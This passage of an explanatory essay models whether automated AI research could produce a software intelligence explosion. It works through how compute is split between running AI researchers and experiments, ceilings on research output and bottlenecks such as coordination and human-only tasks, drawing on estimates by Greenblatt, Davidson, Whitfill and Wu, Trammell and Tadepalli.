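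Bob's world would disappear too. A company with today's chips and one slow employee could use some of the chips to run AI researchers, if it had a good enough model. If it still had too few researchers for its experiments, it would only have to move more chips from experiments to running AI researchers.

### One stock of chips with two uses

Suppose a company has no human staff and C units of compute in total. It uses a share s of the compute to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments. Each researcher needs c units of compute with today's algorithms, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, which starts at 1. The company then has:

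K = (1 − s)C and L = sCA/c

If a company has 100,000 chips and uses a tenth of them for AI researchers that need one chip each, it has 10,000 researchers and 90,000 chips for experiments. If new algorithms halve the compute each researcher needs, the same 10,000 chips can run 20,000 researchers.

The CES function has constant returns, which means that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. If F stands for that function, C can therefore move outside it:

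Research effort = C × F(1 − s, sA/c)

If a company's researchers are AI systems, losing nine tenths of its compute means losing nine tenths of both its experiments and its researchers, so its research effort falls tenfold whatever the value of ρ. Human researchers could carry on without compute if ρ is above 0, but when the researchers are AI systems, effort falls to zero when compute does.

What ρ determines is how much the company gains from better algorithms, which give it more AI researchers but no more compute for experiments. To get the most research from its chips, the company should move them between the two uses until the last chip adds as much either way. With the CES function, that happens when:

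s/(1 − s) = ((1 − α)/α)^σ × (A/c)^(σ − 1)

If σ is below 1, the best share of compute for running AI researchers shrinks as algorithms improve, because fewer chips can run as many researchers as the company needs. The rest goes to experiments. As A grows without limit, research effort approaches C × α^(1/ρ), which is the earlier ceiling with K replaced by C, the company's total compute.

The next table shows how much research effort grows as algorithms improve, if α is 0.5 and the company starts with half its compute on each use. Each percentage is the best share of compute to use for AI researchers.

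| Improvement in algorithms | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.6 times the effort (34%) | 2.8 (41%) | 3.2 (50%) |
| 1,000 times | 7.2 (12%) | 12 (24%) | 32 (50%) |
| 1,000,000 times | 10.6 (2%) | 36 (9%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Ceiling | 11.3 | 64 | none |

The ceilings are twice the 5.7 and 32 for a company with human staff. A company with AI researchers initially uses half its compute to run them, and it gets that half back as they come to need less.

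### How much would a cut in compute hurt?

While discussing export controls on chips, Greenblatt estimated that cutting a company's compute fivefold would make software progress about 2 times slower with human researchers and about 3.5 times slower with fully automated research.

For human researchers, he used a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of about 0.5 for compute, which gives a slowdown of 2.2. For automated research, he also included the loss of four fifths of the AI researchers. The rest would be as fast and clever as before, and a smaller team duplicates less work, so he treated the loss as equivalent to making the whole original team about 2.2 times slower. With an exponent of 0.5 for labour, that slows progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 3.3. He rounded this to 3.5, partly because he expected experiments to matter more once thinking was abundant.

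The simple formula gives a fivefold slowdown because it leaves out duplicated work. Greenblatt's figures are guesses, but they show why a restriction on chips would slow research more after automation than before. With the same exponents, a thousandfold cut in compute would make human research 32 times slower and automated research 178 times slower.

### When does progress keep accelerating?

Whitfill and Wu ask what happens after somebody invents an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. They hold the number of people and the amount of compute fixed, so only the algorithms improve. In their model:

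Growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × (research effort)^λ

Here θ is a constant. Each proportional improvement makes the next one harder to find if φ is below 1 and easier if φ is above 1. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Whitfill and Wu define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in A, which requires A's growth rate to keep rising as A rises.

When A rises by 1%, ideas become harder or easier to find, which changes the growth rate by (φ − 1)%. The company also gets 1% more AI researchers. If labour's elasticity is e, research effort rises by e% and the growth rate by λe%. Progress therefore accelerates as long as φ + λe is greater than 1. The human staff soon make up a negligible part of the labour, so the outcome depends on what happens to e as the number of AI researchers grows:

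| | Labour's elasticity as A grows | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | falls towards 0 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | stays at 1 − α | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | rises towards 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Suppose, for example, that φ = 0.8, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5. Once there are many AI researchers, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 32% if σ is above 1, raises it by 7% if σ equals 1, and lowers it by 13% if σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu find the condition for σ below 1 implausible.

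But these conditions describe what happens eventually. With σ below 1, progress can still accelerate until labour's elasticity has fallen too far. If the company divides its compute well, that elasticity equals s, the share of compute that runs AI researchers. In the example, progress speeds up as long as s is above one third. If s starts at a half, the acceleration ends here:

| | Improvement in algorithms when acceleration ends | Growth rate then, compared with the start |
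|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.4 | 11 times | 13% higher |
| ρ = −0.2 | 64 times | 23% higher |
| ρ = −0.1 | 2,048 times | 45% higher |

These are small increases. In this example, a company would get most of its speedup from the initial switch to AI researchers and little from the feedback loop that followed.

Whitfill and Wu's conditions also assume that better algorithms don't increase the supply of experiments. If Davidson is right that they do, both inputs, and therefore research effort, grow in proportion to A. Explosive growth then requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, whatever the value of σ. But if research needs near-frontier experiments, the low ceiling remains possible.

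### How likely is an explosion?

In his note for Forethought, Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, slightly below the 0 that Forethought's earlier work assumed. He thinks the returns to software research would be comfortably large enough for an explosion if there were no hard bottleneck. He expects a shortage of compute to have little effect at first and perhaps a large effect after a few factors of ten, though he says it could start to matter much sooner or much later.

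He gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on unchanged hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so if better algorithms halve the compute a company needs for the same result, its effective compute doubles.

Progress doesn't have to keep accelerating to meet this definition. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress brings a tenfold gain each year, so a hundred-thousandfold gain would take five years. If automation made research ten times as fast overnight, the company could average half that speed and still reach a hundred-thousandfold gain within a year. A σ below 1 therefore makes an explosion as Whitfill and Wu define it very unlikely, but doesn't rule out one as Davidson defines it.

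The distinction also affects how much the exact value of ρ matters. Progress can be about as fast with ρ = −0.2 as with ρ = 0, but be slowing down in the first case and speeding up in the second. In the example above, progress begins to slow after a 64-fold improvement if ρ is −0.2, and never slows if ρ is 0.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates the loop in more detail. It starts from the same 900-fold increase in cognitive labour as the researcher interviews, but keeps compute for experiments constant. The simulations draw three uncertain numbers from wide ranges:

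| | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (progress accelerates above 1) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | – |

The result is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means total progress at the recent rate, including the part that came from bigger training runs. Three years of progress equal roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so Davidson's hundred-thousandfold threshold would be about five years.

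The simulations assume that σ equals 1, so anyone who believes that compute sets a ceiling should expect less progress than they show. The initial speedup is also uncertain. The five interviewed researchers guessed an average of 5 times for AI progress as a whole when asked directly, but their average rose to 14 times when they estimated each source of speedup separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

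### Experiments that have to wait for one another

More chips don't help with experiments that can't start until others have finished. Davidson's logarithmic formula was a rough attempt to describe this constraint. In that formula, labour's elasticity falls towards zero as effort grows, as it does with a ceiling. Progress can still grow without limit, but it can't keep accelerating if ideas keep getting harder to find.

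Davidson objects that someone has to cherry-pick the point where returns start to diminish in the formula. This objection is weaker for a long feedback loop, because if AI researchers kept multiplying, they would eventually pass that point, wherever it was. It would still be uncertain how far they could get before reaching it.

Training a new model also takes time. Eth and Davidson treat this and the fixed supply of compute for experiments as the two main obstacles to an explosion, although they think both have plausible workarounds. A company could use part of each software improvement to shorten its training runs. If its algorithms became four times as efficient, it could train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time. Forethought ran a version of its simulation in which companies did this, and its broad conclusions didn't change.

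Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that a minimum training time would prevent AI progress from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose one generation of AI takes six months to produce the next, which takes three months to produce its successor, with the time continuing to halve at each step. An unlimited number of generations would then fit into a year. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit, so progress within the year can't be infinite however large each improvement is. It could still be enormous, since twelve tenfold improvements make a trillionfold one.

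### Can a million AI researchers work together?

Whitfill and Wu's exponent λ already allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress 41% faster, and so does every later doubling. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that these gains can't continue forever. His example is a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

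Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input to research, which he calls *parallelization technology*. It includes anything that helps people or AI systems divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the means of using them together. If a company already has as many AI researchers as it can coordinate, more compute doesn't help in the short run. If it has more than that, it could even lose some of them without slowing down.

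Unlike new human researchers, new copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the existing copies know, and they can share code and results without months of training. Trammell expects that switching from people to machines will raise, perhaps by a lot, the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies could eventually build AI systems that differ more in how they think than people do.

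Whether an explosion happens then depends on how quickly coordination improves. If coordination keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual conditions for an explosion apply. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

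Past growth rates can't show which of these is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of coordination, so history contains little evidence about where the coordination limit lies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to solve it. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

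### Which input could run short?

Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, since either could run short. They also list human labour, data and the compute for training models as possible bottlenecks. They cite disagreement among experts about data. One researcher argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, while others argue that better algorithms mostly help models get more out of the data they have.

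A shortage of training compute could stop the loop even if AI researchers had all the experiments they wanted. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

AI capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, and further discoveries are then useless until the company gets more chips. The formula is an exaggerated version of the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the most important innovations help large models more than small ones. But researchers may have found such innovations because companies kept building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for ideas that worked at a fixed size.

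Whatever the bottleneck is, the loop sustains itself only if each gain in capability leads to another at least as large. That condition sets the 15% threshold, which is how much one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity. An extra point takes about 15% more effective compute. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more research effort should eventually make algorithms 15% more efficient, which is enough for another point.

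Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% per index point. They base this on Anthropic staff's reports that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since the first coding agents, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high.

Their model also suggests what share of its research budget a company would have to spend on AI researchers to reach the threshold. Older studies imply that one index point is worth about as much as having 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If a company divides its budget well, having 1% more AI researchers raises research effort by 1% times their share of the budget. For each index point to raise research effort by 15%, AI researchers would then have to account for between half and all of the budget. This result is very rough because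 the two studies behind these numbers used different tasks and models.

That share also depends on how easily thinking can substitute for experiments. If the two are complements, a company will spend a shrinking part of its budget on AI researchers as they become cheaper to run, which moves it away from the threshold. If thinking and experiments are substitutes, the share will grow.

### Work that only people can do

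Until AI systems can do every part of research, people could be the scarce input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61. Suppose that p is the share that AI can do and that the compute to run AI researchers is unlimited. Research output then has this ceiling:

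Human labour × (1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Ceiling, compared with the same people working without AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 times |
| 90% | about 370 times |
| 99% | about 130,000 times |

This brings back a version of Bob's world. If Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of today's human labour and does the last 10% of tasks, then even with unlimited AI help he can produce at most about 1/27 of what today's staff could produce without AI. If he does only the last 1%, he can produce up to 13 times as much as they could.

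Getting near these ceilings takes a great many AI researchers. If a company can run only as much AI labour as it already has human labour, research output can at most double, even if AI can do every task. Tadepalli therefore finds that, for an explosion, each doubling of the research done so far has to more than double both the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Rapid progress on one condition can't make up for failure on the other.

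Tadepalli estimated both from recent trends. For the human-only tasks, he used METR's measurements of the length of task AI systems can complete, which he expects to keep growing as software improves. He calculated that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that only people can still do. At his central estimates, a doubling of research raises the ceiling 11-fold but makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient to run, barely enough for an explosion.

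Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates. The result depends most on how fast AI becomes more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

He notes that his model leaves out experimental compute. If running experiments were another complementary task, and a fixed number of chips could run only a limited number of them, research would have a ceiling even if AI could do everything else. Because ideas get harder to find in his model, none of the simulations would then produce an explosion. The 49% figure applies only if enough thinking can keep increasing what researchers learn from the same chips.
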